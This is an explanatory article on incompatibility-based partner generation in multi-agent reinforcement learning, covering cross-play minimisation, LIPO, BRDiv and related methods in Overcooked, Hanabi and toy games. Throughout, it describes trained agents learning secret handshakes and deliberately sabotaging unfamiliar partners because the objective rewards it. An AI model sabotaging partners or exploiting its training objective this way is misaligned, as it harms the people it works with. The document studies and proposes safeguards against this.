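# Self-sabotage in incompatibility-based partner generation, and the remedies for it

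## Finding new training partners by looking for incompatibility

Incompatibility-based partner generation creates practice partners for an agent that will later have to cooperate with strangers, human or artificial. It is a technique in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers train each new partner to score well with its own kind and badly with the partners they already have. They reason that players who cannot work together must be approaching the task differently. That inference can fail because a partner can also score badly with outsiders by recognizing them and sabotaging the game, which lowers its own score as much as theirs.

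The kitchen game Overcooked is a common test bed. Two cooks pick up onions, drop them into pots, fill a dish with the soup and hand it in at a counter, as often as they can before time runs out. Every delivery earns both cooks the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The hard part is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

### The terms

Overcooked is a two-player common-reward game. At each time step, both players observe the state and choose an action. The two actions determine the next state and a reward, which both players receive. A policy gives the probability of each action for each observation. J(A, B) is the expected total reward over an episode when policy A controls one player and policy B controls the other.

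A convention is one of several ways of playing together that would work if everyone followed it. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, define it as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. For example, one cook might stay at the stove while the other fetches onions and delivers the soup. They could swap roles and do just as well, but both must agree on who does what.

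Self-play is play between copies of an agent or between agents trained together in the same convention. Cross-play is play between agents from different conventions. The terms also refer to the resulting scores, so J(A, A) is A's self-play score and J(A, B) is its cross-play score with B. A best response to a partner is a policy that scores as high as possible with that partner.

### Why self-play is not enough

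The simplest way to train a cook is to pair it with a copy of itself and adjust the policy until the score stops rising. At that point each player is a best response to the other, and training no longer improves the agent. Suppose the pair has settled on handing over onions from the right. A human who brings them from the left creates a situation that two copies never produce. That situation never affected the score in training, so the policy's behaviour in it is more or less accidental.

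Sarkar and colleagues measured how much worse their self-play agent did with people than with its own copy, using 25 paid participants in 40-second rounds of Overcooked. In a layout called Coordination Ring, where the cooks easily bump into each other, the agent delivered an average of 3.47 dishes with its copy but only 2.08 with the participants. Some of the drop may be because people are slower than programs, but probably not all of it, since eight other people averaged 3.25 dishes with a practised human partner. Several participants said the self-play agent froze or stood in their way holding an onion.

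The usual remedy has two stages, which *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) explains by analogy with languages. Researchers first train a population of teams, each with its own language and often unable to work with the others. They then train a single generalist with the whole population, and it learns to use whichever language its partner speaks. The generalist can only learn what the population contains, so if all the teams speak dialects of one language, training with more of them adds very little.

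### Two routes to the same onion

An obvious way to get varied partners is to reward them for acting differently. ADAP (2021) compares the probabilities that two policies assign to each action in each state and pushes those probabilities apart. TrajeDi (2021) compares whole trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that policies produce.

However, actions can differ without affecting the partner. Two Overcooked teams might split the work identically, except that their cooks take different paths to the onions. A cook from one team could then replace a cook from the other and the soup would arrive just as before, yet the teams are far apart by ADAP's measure because their cooks make different moves. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023) makes a similar point about a walking agent, which could satisfy a measure of this type by deviating at one time step without learning a new style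 of walking.

In *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) call such differences superficial. Two partners differ only superficially if a single best response works for both. In their example, a learner earns a reward by reaching the same landmark as its teammate. Training it with teammates that take different winding paths to landmark A teaches it only to go to A, so it fails with a teammate heading for B. Training it with two teammates that take ordinary paths, one to each landmark, would teach it to follow its teammate to either one.

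Sarkar and colleagues built a small game, Blind Bandits, in which this failure is easy to count. Two players each make k moves, left or right, without seeing the other's moves. They earn a reward S if the first player's first move is left and the second player's last move is left, whatever happens in between. They earn a reward G if the first player's first move is right, the second player's last move is right, and every other move is left. Anything else earns nothing.

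With k = 3 there are 64 possible joint sequences of moves. Sixteen earn S, one earns G and the other 47 earn zero. The sequences that earn S are all compatible with one another because they share the two moves that matter. None is compatible with the sequence that earns G.

Ordinary training starts to favor S almost immediately. While both players still move at random, opening left earns S half the time. Opening right earns G only if the other five moves are all correct, which has a 1 in 32 chance, so left looks better unless G is more than sixteen times as large as S. A reward for acting differently does not help much, because sixteen different sequences earn S and players can vary among them. When Sarkar and colleagues trained pairs of conventions with a version of ADAP from ten random starting points, both members of the pair almost always ended at S. Increasing the diversity weight led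 to G only inconsistently and made training less stable.

Some games don't need special measures. Sriraman and colleagues ran plain self-play from different random seeds and found enough variety for their purposes in a repeated matching game and in a game where two players must meet at a landmark. They checked the cross-play scores to make sure the population contained incompatible groups. Relying on different seeds works when the runs reach different solutions, which rarely happens in Blind Bandits.

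### The objective, and the factor it drops

Cross-play minimisation replaces the comparison of actions with a comparison of scores. A designer who already has some conventions trains the next one to maximise

J(new, new) − α · J(new, most compatible existing convention),

where α is a weight that the designer chooses. The first term asks for competence. The second is a penalty for working well with a convention that the designer already has.

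In Blind Bandits, suppose the first convention earns S. With α = 1, any other way of earning S has a value of S − S = 0, because it works perfectly with the first convention. The G convention keeps its full value because it scores nothing in cross-play with the first. Sarkar and colleagues found that the second convention consistently went to G across ten starting points. By the same arithmetic, G would be chosen even if it were worth less than S. This matters for training because the people an agent meets may well have settled on a second-best way of doing things. The effect is weaker with a smaller α, since a duplicate keeps a value of (1 − α)S and G is chosen only if it is worth more than that.

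Sarkar and colleagues derive a justification for the objective that extends beyond this one game from what they call a nearest-neighbour score. For the set D of conventions found so far, the score N(D) is the best score that any convention in D achieves with a given partner, averaged over all the partners the agent might meet at test time. If N(D) is high, D contains a good match for most of the partners the agent is likely to meet.

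Now add a new convention to the set. No partner is worse served than before, because the old conventions are all still available. For partners who follow the new convention itself, the best available score used to be J(new, most compatible existing convention), and it is now at least J(new, new). If p(new) is the probability of meeting such a partner, then N(D) must rise by at least

p(new) · [J(new, new) − J(new, most compatible existing convention)].

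This is a lower bound, since it ignores whatever the new convention does for everybody else. It also explains why the new convention is compared with the most compatible existing convention and not with the average one. A new convention that duplicates one of seven existing conventions and fails with the other six would look quite original on average, yet add nothing to the set.

The expression in square brackets is the training objective with α = 1. What has gone missing is p(new).

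The omission matters because some candidates are far more likely than others to turn up as real partners. If all were equally likely, accounting for likelihood would multiply every candidate's value by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose two candidates both have a self-play score of 5. The first scores 3 with its closest existing convention, and one partner in five plays that way, so adding it raises N(D) by at least 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The second scores 0 with every existing convention, but only one partner in a thousand plays like it, so adding it raises N(D) by at least 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. The objective gives the first candidate a value of 2 and the second a value of 5, so training will favor the second even though hardly any partners play like it.

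Designers drop the factor because they have no practical way to compute it. The future partners are often people, and sampling enough human play inside a training loop is too expensive. The Overcooked study suggests how uneven p(new) can be. Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions for each kitchen, using the objective above with a safeguard against sabotage, and trained a generalist on them. They then used a classifier to estimate which convention each moment of the participants' play most resembled. In Coordination Ring, among the moments that clearly matched a convention, half matched the first, which came from plain self-play, and almost none matched three of the others. In a second kitchen, Cramped Room, the first convention accounted for only 5 per cent and the fifth for 45 per cent. The participants were playing with an agent trained on those same eight conventions, so its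 habits must have affected these figures. Even so, it would have been hard to predict which conventions people would use.

A low p(new) can mean that a partner cooks soup in an unusual but honest way. It can also mean that the partner sabotages strangers, which the objective encourages. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) make the same observation about adversarial training in cooperative games generally.

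### LIPO, BRDiv and the order of training

Several papers from 2022 and 2023 developed this objective. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, introduced LIPO, which trains a whole population at once and penalises each member for its cross-play score with the most compatible other member. They proved that incompatible policies cannot be similar. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) gives a quantitative version: if a new partner's score with a fixed agent falls short of an old partner's by more than some fraction ε, then the distance between the two partners' policies is greater than ε. These results guarantee that the policies differ somewhere, but not that the difference amounts to another way of doing the task.

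In their poster on LIPO, Charakorn and colleagues reported that it found more solutions than the comparison methods in both a one-step matrix game and a rendezvous game, including solutions with lower rewards than the best one. In one version of the rendezvous game, a population of four discovered all four landmarks. The researchers also added a second, optional term that encourages variation within a convention, such as different paths to the same landmark, since compatible partners may still behave differently.

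In Overcooked with several recipes, the partners' recipe preferences were less distinct. In a sample run of eight partners published by Charakorn and colleagues, two preferred tomato and carrot salad, two preferred chopped lettuce, and a fifth made either chopped lettuce or chopped tomato. These partners may have differed in how they shared the work, which their recipe preferences would not show. Generalists trained with such populations were still more robust. *n-LIPO* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2025) extends the method to teams of more than two.

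BRDiv, the method of Rahman and colleagues, gives every partner its own best response and trains all of them together. For K partners, this produces a K × K table of each partner's score with each best response. Diagonal entries, where a partner meets its own best response, should be high and the others low. Collecting the terms of the formula gives each diagonal entry a weight of 2K − 1 and every other entry a weight of −2. BRDiv therefore penalises compatibility across the whole table, whereas LIPO penalises only the closest match. Learners trained with BRDiv's partners did better with unfamiliar, near-optimal teammates than learners whose partners came from methods based on actions or trajectories.

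LIPO and BRDiv both train their partners simultaneously, so each partner must become incompatible with others that are still changing. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, warn that LIPO's concurrent training can be unstable. Sarkar and colleagues instead train the first convention by self-play, then train each new one against the earlier ones, which are frozen. Because the earlier conventions stay fixed, the penalty depends only on the policy in training, and they found this process more stable. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* also works in rounds, but measures each new group of partners against a single agent that has already learned to work with all the earlier ones.

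Training partners one at a time lets a designer add a new partner without changing the earlier ones. It also gives the first convention a good deal of influence over the rest, because self-play converges on whichever convention is easiest to find and every later one has to differ from it. To identify the most compatible predecessor, the designer must keep pairing the new partner with every frozen convention. Loo and colleagues point out that the amount of play needed to train each new partner grows faster than the population does.

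## How low cross-play comes to reward handshakes and sabotage

Under cross-play minimisation, delivering a soup raises a cook's training reward in self-play and lowers it in cross-play. Episodes aren't labelled as one or the other, so the policy must select actions based on its observations. This becomes a problem when those observations reveal which kind of episode it is in.

### From a change of sign to a handshake

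A history is everything a player has observed and done so far in an episode. Let P_self(h) and P_cross(h) be the probabilities that history h arises in self-play and in cross-play. Let Q_self(h, a) and Q_cross(h, a) be the reward that the team can still expect if the player now takes action a. Roughly, training favors the action with the highest value of

P_self(h) · Q_self(h, a) − α · P_cross(h) · Q_cross(h, a).

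If a history is equally likely in self-play and cross-play, and both partners would respond in the same way, the two terms differ only by the factor α. The most helpful action then still scores highest as long as α is below 1. If the history arises only in cross-play, the first term is zero, and the action that scores highest is the one that earns the team least.

The two settings usually produce different histories because the partner is a different policy in each. Sarkar and colleagues note that the histories can differ as early as the second time step, once each player has seen the other's opening move. Training adjusts the policy's actions after each kind of history. After an unfamiliar move by the partner, helpful actions lower the training reward, so the policy learns to avoid them without needing any concept of an outsider or intention to cheat.

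Sabotage in those situations does not lower the self-play score. Under plain self-play, the response to an onion from the unexpected side is arbitrary, but cross-play minimisation trains the policy to choose whichever response lowers the cross-play score most.

When two conventions play so similarly that an outsider would be hard to spot, a policy can add a move that makes the difference visible. Sarkar and colleagues illustrate such a handshake with an example from Overcooked, in which one cook begins by setting a plate down in an odd place. A partner from the same convention picks it up, while a partner from another convention carries on fetching onions. If the plate hasn't moved, the first cook ruins the game, for example by doing nothing for the rest of the episode. Because the plate stays in view, even a policy without memory can check whether it has been moved.

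The handshake takes a little time away from cooking, but it can still raise the training objective. A change in behaviour that lowers the self-play score by c and the cross-play score by d raises the objective whenever c < αd.

As a made-up example, suppose a duplicate of the existing convention delivers 5 dishes in both self-play and cross-play. With α = 0.5, its value is 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Adding a handshake lowers its self-play score by 0.1 but lets it reduce cross-play to zero, so its value rises to 4.9. A cook with a different division of labour might deliver 4.5 dishes in self-play and 1 with the existing convention, for a value of 4. Training would therefore favour the duplicate with the handshake over the cook with a new division of labour.

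### A token game with one way to win

A small game isolates the problem. Two players each show a token, x or y, at the same time. Each sees the other's token and then either works or spoils. Each receives 1 if both work and 0 otherwise. The tokens don't affect the reward, so the only real way to succeed is for both players to work.

The existing convention shows x and then works, regardless of what its partner shows. A newcomer's value is its self-play score minus α times its cross-play score with that convention.

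| Newcomer | Self-play | Cross-play | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows x, always works | 1 | 1 | 1 − α |
| Shows y, always works | 1 | 1 | 1 − α |
| Shows x, always spoils | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows y, works after "own y, partner y", spoils after "own y, partner x" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A sincere newcomer scores 1 − α whichever token it shows. The newcomer in the last row scores 1, the highest possible score, because self-play cannot exceed 1 and cross-play cannot fall below 0. It therefore beats the sincere newcomer for every positive α. Yet it contributes no new way of playing, since it plays with copies of itself exactly as the existing convention does and differs only in refusing to cooperate with other partners.

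The token y makes this possible. A newcomer that shows x sees "own x, partner x" in both self-play and cross-play, so it has to do the same thing in both. If it spoiled, it would lose 1 in self-play and gain only α in cross-play.

The calculation also shows when sabotage raises the newcomer's objective. Suppose the newcomer works in every situation and shows y with probability q. If it starts to spoil after "own y, partner x", it loses 2q(1 − q) in self-play, because either copy can end up in that position. Its cross-play score falls by q. The change raises the objective when αq exceeds 2q(1 − q), that is, when q is greater than 1 − α/2. With α = 0.5, the newcomer must already show y in more than three quarters of its games. Below that threshold, its copies would sabotage each other too often, so the arbitrary habit of showing y has to be established before it can be used to tell copies from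 outsiders.

A one-token opening allows only one password besides the existing convention's x, but longer openings allow many more. If the players showed three tokens in a row before working, there would be eight possible sequences. The existing convention uses one, and each of the other seven could become the password of a separate newcomer. Each of the eight conventions would score 1 with itself and 0 with the others. The population would look perfectly diverse in a table of cross-play scores, even though every member wins in the same way.

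### When players cannot recognise each other

A handshake works only if players can see what their partners do. If the players in the token game could not see each other's tokens, a newcomer that showed y could not tell whether its partner had shown x or y. It would have to either always work, for a value of 1 − α, or always spoil, for a value of 0. Sarkar and colleagues therefore say that handshakes are impossible in games where the partner's actions are invisible, such as Blind Bandits, and that these games need no safeguard against them.

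Hiding a partner's actions is enough only if their effects are hidden too. A cook that cannot see its partner might still notice that nobody has moved the plate.

Rahman, Cui and Stone, in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, used this condition to avoid sabotage in one of their experiments. In a repeated matrix game, where each player picks one of three actions and a table gives the shared reward, they removed all information about the teammate from the players' observations. Their generalist could then identify a teammate only from the reward at the end of each episode.

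Few tasks allow designers to hide the observations that let an agent recognize its partner, because cooperation depends on most of them. In Overcooked, for example, a cook that cannot see its partner cannot take the onion the partner holds out or step aside when the partner comes through with a plate.

### Sabotage without recognition

Cross-play minimisation can end in sabotage even when no policy can tell self-play from cross-play. Lauffer and colleagues describe matrix games in which both players move once, at the same time, and see nothing beforehand, so the single observation is identical in both settings.

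Suppose one action earns a player slightly less reward than another in self-play, with its own partner, and far less in cross-play, with a partner from the existing convention. By the comparison above, training favors this action whenever the self-play loss is less than α times the cross-play loss. The action may even be dominated, meaning that some alternative would do better whatever the partner did, so a player trying to succeed would never pick it.

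In a kitchen game, for example, a cook could always take a slow route that cuts across its partner's path. A partner that shares the cook's convention would have learned to wait, so the pair would lose only a few seconds. An outsider would keep walking into the cook and lose most of the game. The cook behaves the same way in every episode, so it doesn't need to know who its partner is.

The two kinds of sabotage affect the saboteur's self-play score differently. A policy that recognises outsiders can reserve its sabotage for them, so its self-play score may be perfect except for a small loss from the handshake, whereas a policy that relies on a slightly worse action loses some score in every self-play game. Making outsiders harder to recognise therefore addresses only the first kind. Lauffer and colleagues define self-sabotage as behaviour that a training objective produces and that runs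 against the agent's own incentive in the underlying game. This definition covers both kinds because it does not depend on recognition.

Neither handshakes nor sabotage was possible in Rahman and colleagues' blindfolded matrix game. Each of its three actions is the best reply to one of the partner's actions, so there is no dominated action to exploit.

Lauffer and colleagues also looked for sabotage in Overcooked. In Cramped Room, policies trained by direct cross-play minimisation earned a reward of 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play. Recordings showed that in cross-play, the agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner could not finish a dish. Recognition seems a likelier cause than a fixed habit of blocking, because the same agents served plenty of dishes in self-play, although Lauffer and colleagues suspect that larger games also contain choices like the ones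 in their matrix.

### Counting bad plays in Hanabi

The most detailed measurements come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see their partner's cards but not their own. The cards have five colours and ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in rank order. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards from a deck of 50. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. A hint identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank and uses one of eight tokens. Discarding a card restores a token.

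If a player plays a card that is not the next one for its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when the deck runs out or the team loses its third life. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, up to 25, but a team that loses all three lives scores zero.

Hanabi suits the study of conventions because a hint can carry more than its literal content. One team might use colour hints to mean "play this card", while another uses rank hints for that purpose. Sabotage is also easy in Hanabi. Both players see every action, so they can soon recognise an outsider, and three wrong cards reduce the score to zero.

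*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* includes a baseline called self-play worst response, which minimises cross-play scores directly. It trains a new policy to differ from a fixed existing policy, the repulser. Each training game is self-play with probability 0.75 and cross-play with the repulser with probability 0.25, and all rewards in the cross-play games are inverted. Partners never change during a game. These probabilities correspond to α = 0.25/0.75, or one third.

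The researchers used four repulsers and trained three new policies against each. Rank Bot tends to hint ranks, and Color Bot tends to hint colours. Clone Bot learned from records of human games. The fourth came from off-belief learning (OBL), a training method that keeps private signals from gaining meaning. To measure sabotage, the researchers counted how often a new policy played a card when the information already revealed to it showed that the card was unplayable.

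| Repulser | Self-play score of the new policy | Cross-play score with the repulser | Unplayable cards knowingly played per cross-play game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 23.86 | 0.00 | 2.36 |
| Color Bot | 23.90 | 0.01 | 1.14 |
| Clone Bot | 23.90 | 0.00 | 2.17 |
| OBL | 23.82 | 0.00 | 2.04 |

The new policies can clearly play Hanabi well, since they score within about a point of the maximum with their own copies, but they deliberately lose with the repulser. Each wrong card loses one of the team's three lives, so two or more knowing misplays per game is close to the most the rules permit. An OBL agent in self-play makes 0.057 such plays per game, through mistakes and risky bets. Overall, the new policies caused 2.67 of the three lost lives per game.

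The lower count against Color Bot probably understates the sabotage. A colour hint does not immediately prove that a card is unplayable, so these policies played cards they had no hint about. The researchers did not count those plays because the policy could not be sure that such a play would fail.

These figures suggest that the policy recognizes its partner. If it played two useless cards in every game, it could not average almost 24 points with itself, so its choice of cards must depend on what it has seen of its partner.

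The sabotage also spread to partners for which training had not rewarded it. A policy still knowingly played an average of 1.57 unplayable cards per game with the three repulsers it had not trained against. The researchers say scores were near zero with virtually every outside partner, which is a slight overstatement. In their table, ten of the twelve pairings of a new policy with an unfamiliar repulser scored below 2, but the other two, both with Rank Bot, reached about 10. The four repulsers scored between about 5 and 23 with one another, even though their conventions also differ.

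New policies trained against the same repulser from different random starting points also failed with each other. Their average score ranged from 0.64 for those trained against Rank Bot to 6.22 for those trained against Clone Bot. Apparently they had learned to recognize their own copies more than the repulser, and treated almost any other play as a cue to lose.

Even so, the researchers found that the policies differed meaningfully from the repulser in how they responded to their partner's previous move, so they were not simply copies of it with sabotage added. A policy can have both a new convention and a habit of sabotage, and a cross-play score of zero doesn't show how much each contributes.

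Loo and colleagues measured sabotage in a simpler setting, the rendezvous game with four landmarks. They added a boundary and ended the episode as soon as an agent crossed it, which gave agents an easy way to sabotage the game. They then trained eight agents with LIPO and paired each with the agents before it in the list. The second and third agents ended every episode early, and the fourth ended a third of its episodes early. The published average rate of early endings is 59 per cent, but it includes a zero for the first agent, which had no earlier agent to play with. The average for the other seven is about 67 per cent.

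Leaving the field is an imperfect sign of sabotage, because a clumsy agent might do it by mistake. The LIPO agents were not especially skilled here, averaging a self-play reward of 2.12, while two methods with safeguards against sabotage reached 21.50 and 30.67. Some of the early endings may therefore have been mistakes.

### Learning from a saboteur

Rahman and colleagues explain that a generalist training with a saboteur earns a good score only if, while exploring, it happens to perform the same sequence of actions as the saboteur's intended partner. With three tokens in the token game, a learner that shows them at random hits the right sequence once in eight tries on average. With ten tokens, it would do so about once in a thousand. Every other attempt earns zero, so the score doesn't show which token was wrong or whether the learner was getting closer.

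Lauffer and colleagues add that a partner is useful only if its failures teach the learner something it can act on. If they fail because the learner went clockwise and should have gone anticlockwise, the learner can change direction, but no response helps against a partner that sabotages the game whatever the learner does. A learner that does find the password has learned a fact about only one artificial partner, because a human cook will never ask for it.

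Some training methods avoid the search for the password. Sarkar and colleagues trained their generalist partly by imitation, using recordings of each convention in self-play. These recordings would contain the handshakes but not the sabotage, which happens in cross-play. A generalist that copied the handshakes might leave plates in odd places when playing with people, who wouldn't know what to do with them.

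The same study offers some evidence of harm with human partners. Sarkar and colleagues trained one generalist on conventions from direct cross-play minimisation, and another on conventions from the same method with mixed-play added as a safeguard. With the 25 participants in Coordination Ring, the generalist trained without mixed-play delivered an average of 2.48 dishes, and the one trained with it delivered 3.68. In Cramped Room the averages were 4.28 and 4.72. One participant played a perfect first round with the generalist trained without mixed-play, with both cooks always moving clockwise, but in the second round the agent would not pick up an onion or a plate.

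Sabotage may not account for the whole gap. In Coordination Ring, the unprotected generalist delivered 3.06 dishes when paired with its own copy, against 5.36 for the protected one, so it was weaker even without an unfamiliar partner. In both kitchens, it still outperformed the agent trained by plain self-play when paired with people, so training with a population that may contain saboteurs was apparently better than training without one.

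Loo and colleagues' results go against the expectation of harm. They trained one generalist with partners from LIPO and another with partners from CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues' method with mixed-play, and tested both with new partners in five Overcooked kitchens. The LIPO-trained generalist delivered an average of 5.66 dishes and the CoMeDi-trained one 5.11. Even when the new partners came from CoMeDi, the LIPO-trained generalist delivered slightly more, 6.42 dishes to 6.25.

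This counts against the claim that sabotage ruins training, but does not settle it. Loo and colleagues measured sabotage in the rendezvous game but not in these kitchens, so nobody knows how much the LIPO partners sabotaged here. The test partners in this comparison also came from cross-play minimisation, a third of them from LIPO itself, so an agent that had learned to cope with such partners could do well without being any better with people.

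Rahman and colleagues object to excluding saboteurs. They argue that a future teammate might behave that way, so a fully general method should allow for it. They are therefore unwilling to assume that the likelihood factor p(new) is zero for saboteurs. Sarkar and colleagues expect it to be very low, because they do not expect agents to meet such partners.

Practice with one handshaking policy would not prepare a generalist for the next. A saboteur that requires a plate beside the sink teaches the learner nothing about one that requires an onion by the door, and the number of possible handshakes grows exponentially with their length. People sometimes give up on a partner who does something odd, though, and a generalist may well need to handle that. Rahman and colleagues list techniques for discouraging sabotage as a promising extension of their method.

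## Telling sabotage from a genuinely different convention

Suppose the cooks in an existing convention always circle the kitchen clockwise. A designer trains three newcomers, and each delivers 5 dishes with its own partner and none with a cook from that convention. The first circles anticlockwise, so it meets the other cook head-on and each waits for the other to give way. The second circles clockwise but freezes if an onion arrives a moment later than it did in training. The third also circles clockwise, but it starts with the plate handshake and blocks the stove if its partner gets the handshake wrong. Cross-play minimisation scores all three the same, although only the first plays in a new way.

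### Three causes of a low score

The anticlockwise cook is incompatible with the existing convention. Each way of moving works when both players follow it, but the two don't work together. The cook that freezes is brittle because training never produced a late onion, so the policy has no useful response to one. The cook with the plate sabotages the game because it lowers the shared reward in a way that no sincere attempt at the task would require.

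Brittleness and sabotage can look the same in the kitchen, since both may leave a cook standing still. But a saboteur responds badly because training rewarded it for doing so, while a brittle policy's bad response is an accident that training never corrected.

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* gives both as reasons not to treat low cross-play as proof of a distinct strategy. In the Cramped Room kitchen, an honest cook and a saboteur can each score close to zero in cross-play. Lauffer and colleagues took a policy that scored 240 in self-play and searched for a partner that would do badly with it while still playing sensibly. They found one that circles anticlockwise, and the pair scored 4.6. The cooks that sabotaged play by blocking the plate dispenser scored 1.25.

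A cross-play score also measures a pair, so it doesn't show which player is at fault. In the anticlockwise case, the cooks' conventions clashed and they blocked each other, each expecting the other to move aside. The pair failed almost completely because neither adapted, and the failure might have been avoided if either cook had been more flexible.

Lauffer and colleagues saw a milder outcome in STORM, a grid game where two agents collect red and green coins. When the agents meet, the game draws one coin from each agent's collection and rewards both if the colours match. The researchers trained a pair of conventions under a constraint meant to rule out sabotage. In cross-play, the agents first collected different colours, but then picked up a matching coin and earned part of the reward, so their score never fell to zero. A reduced score can therefore be better evidence of a new convention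 than a score of zero.

### Where the definitions disagree

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* seeks "reasonable" partners, which it informally defines as those that don't sabotage, don't rely on arbitrary choices between equivalent options, and lose performance gradually as their partners become less familiar. The rule against arbitrary choices excludes some players who are trying to win. For example, a team might give red hints a special meaning, but Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so it could just as well have chosen blue, and another training run might do so.

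Sarkar and colleagues ask for "good faith", meaning that a policy keeps trying to do the task even when its partner behaves like an outsider. The team with the red hints would meet this standard. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) define good faith more precisely in *ROTATE*. They say a player acts in good faith if some partner could still do well with it from the situations it reaches with a stranger. A handshaking saboteur fails this test if it keeps spoiling the game after its own partner takes over.

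A player can act in good faith and still have a bad habit that it shows to everyone. One of Lauffer and colleagues' matrix games illustrates this. One player chooses a row, the other a column, and both receive the number where the row and column meet.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The pairs (A, C) and (B, E) are two good conventions. Each earns 1 in self-play, and mixing them earns 0. If the column player in the first pair switches from C to D, self-play drops only to 0.9, but the score with the other pair's row player drops from 0 to −1, so cross-play minimisation can favour the switch. D is dominated because it earns less than C whichever row the partner picks.

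Lauffer and colleagues call this sabotage because the player acts against its own incentive in the game. But the player largely meets the standard of good faith, since it does nearly as well as possible with its own partner and cannot treat a stranger differently in a game that ends after one move. The Hanabi researchers' account of sabotage doesn't fit this case either, because it depends on recognising the partner.

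Lauffer and colleagues also compare the scores directly, allowing cross-play to fall only where this raises self-play. Switching to D breaks this rule because it lowers both scores. Spoiling the game after a failed handshake also breaks it, because this lowers cross-play without raising self-play. Taken literally, the rule also rules out brittleness, such as freezing when an onion arrives late, which does nothing for self-play even if no part of training encouraged it. But their definition of self-sabotage concerns irrational behaviour that results from the training objective. A plain self-play agent never had an objective at odds with the game, so its freezing is hard to call self-sabotage.

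Judging players by their incentives can exclude conventions that people might use. In another of the matrix games, (A, C) and (B, D) each earn 0.9 in self-play and 0 in cross-play, but the column player has a third action, E, that earns 1 with either row. Lauffer and colleagues describe the first two pairs as artificially diverse because E is the column player's only rational choice. That criticism is fair for a training method that could have found E, but two people who settled on (A, C) years ago and never tried E would have a convention in the ordinary sense, and an agent might well have to work with them.

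None of these has become the accepted standard. Wang and colleagues list a more formal definition of self-sabotage among the open problems.

### Tests and their blind spots

The most direct test is to count actions that plainly harm the team. Sarkar and colleagues built a small game for this, called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five spaces, and in each of two turns, both must move one or two spaces left or right. They score a point if they land on the same space and otherwise take a small penalty that grows with the distance between them. A player who steps off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Nobody has a good reason to do this, so it is a clear sign of sabotage.

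A convention trained by directly minimising cross-play stepped off in 16 per cent of its cross-play games. When Sarkar and colleagues added a light version of their safeguard, the policy never stepped off, but it still chose poor moves to keep cross-play low. Its self-play score was 1.808 out of a possible 2. Counting falls would not have detected the poor moves.

Lauffer and colleagues added a similar marker to STORM by subtracting 0.1 from each agent's reward for every time step that either spent in the top-left square. This helps because the lowest possible score in the ordinary game is zero, which agents can get through either sabotage or incompetence. With the penalty square available, policies trained with CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues' method, earned a large negative reward in cross-play, while agents trained under Lauffer and colleagues' constraint avoided the square. A marker like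 this only detects the kind of sabotage it makes convenient, so it would miss a policy that blocks a corridor instead.

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* combines several measurements to compare policies from direct cross-play minimisation with policies from ADVERSITY, the paper's own method, which adds a safeguard based on off-belief learning. The ranges below cover the four repulsers.

| | Direct minimisation | ADVERSITY |
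|---|---|---|
| Score with the repulser | 0.00–0.01 | 1.94–9.07 |
| Unplayable cards knowingly played per game with the repulser | 1.14–2.36 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Lives lost by the new policy, out of three | 2.67 | 1.42 |
| Score between policies trained separately against the same repulser | 0.64–6.22 | 8.33–24.09 |

The count of knowing misplays separates the two groups cleanly, but it misses blind plays, which counting lost lives includes. The ADVERSITY policies lost about half of the three lives, as expected if two sincere players misread each other equally often. However, a policy could use hints to lure its partner into playing the wrong cards, and the lost lives would then be counted against the partner.

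Agreement between separately trained policies is a poorer guide to sabotage. The best result for direct minimisation, 6.22, isn't far below the worst for ADVERSITY, 8.33. Low agreement means that the policies learn something different in each run, which could be a password or just an arbitrary meaning for a hint.

Pairing a policy with held-out partners, which it never met in training, shows whether it fails with every partner or only with some. An ADVERSITY policy trained against Rank Bot scored about 2 with Rank Bot, 10 with Clone Bot, and 20 with each of Color Bot and OBL, so it evidently plays well with partners whose habits suit it. For Balance Beam, Sarkar and colleagues wrote two simple partners by hand, one that breaks ties by moving left and one that breaks them by moving right. Their first convention resembled the right-leaning partner. The second, trained by direct minimisation,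 averaged 1.128 with the left-leaning partner and −0.656 with the right-leaning one, so it had learned a different convention as well as a way to sabotage.

Failure with every held-out partner is harder to interpret. The Hanabi researchers treat near-zero scores with almost everyone as a warning sign in policies trained by direct minimisation. Yet one of their ADVERSITY policies, trained against OBL, also scored below 2.5 with all four repulsers. Policies of this type averaged only 0.09 knowing misplays per game with OBL. They had learned to discard their last card to signal that the partner should play, which may explain the low scores, since a stranger would have no reason to read a discard that way. A genuine convention can look like sabotage if none of the held-out partners share it.

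A tester can also pair the policy with a stranger, swap in the policy's own partner at a random moment in the game, and check whether the team recovers. Sarkar and colleagues offer a rough benchmark. Since the swap comes halfway through on average, a policy that carries on smoothly should earn slightly less than half its self-play score from then on.

The result needs careful interpretation because the stranger may have left the kitchen in a state that no team could fix quickly. A saboteur can also do its damage before the swap, for instance by losing all three lives in Hanabi. The player who always chooses D in the matrix game passes the test easily, because its own partner barely suffers.

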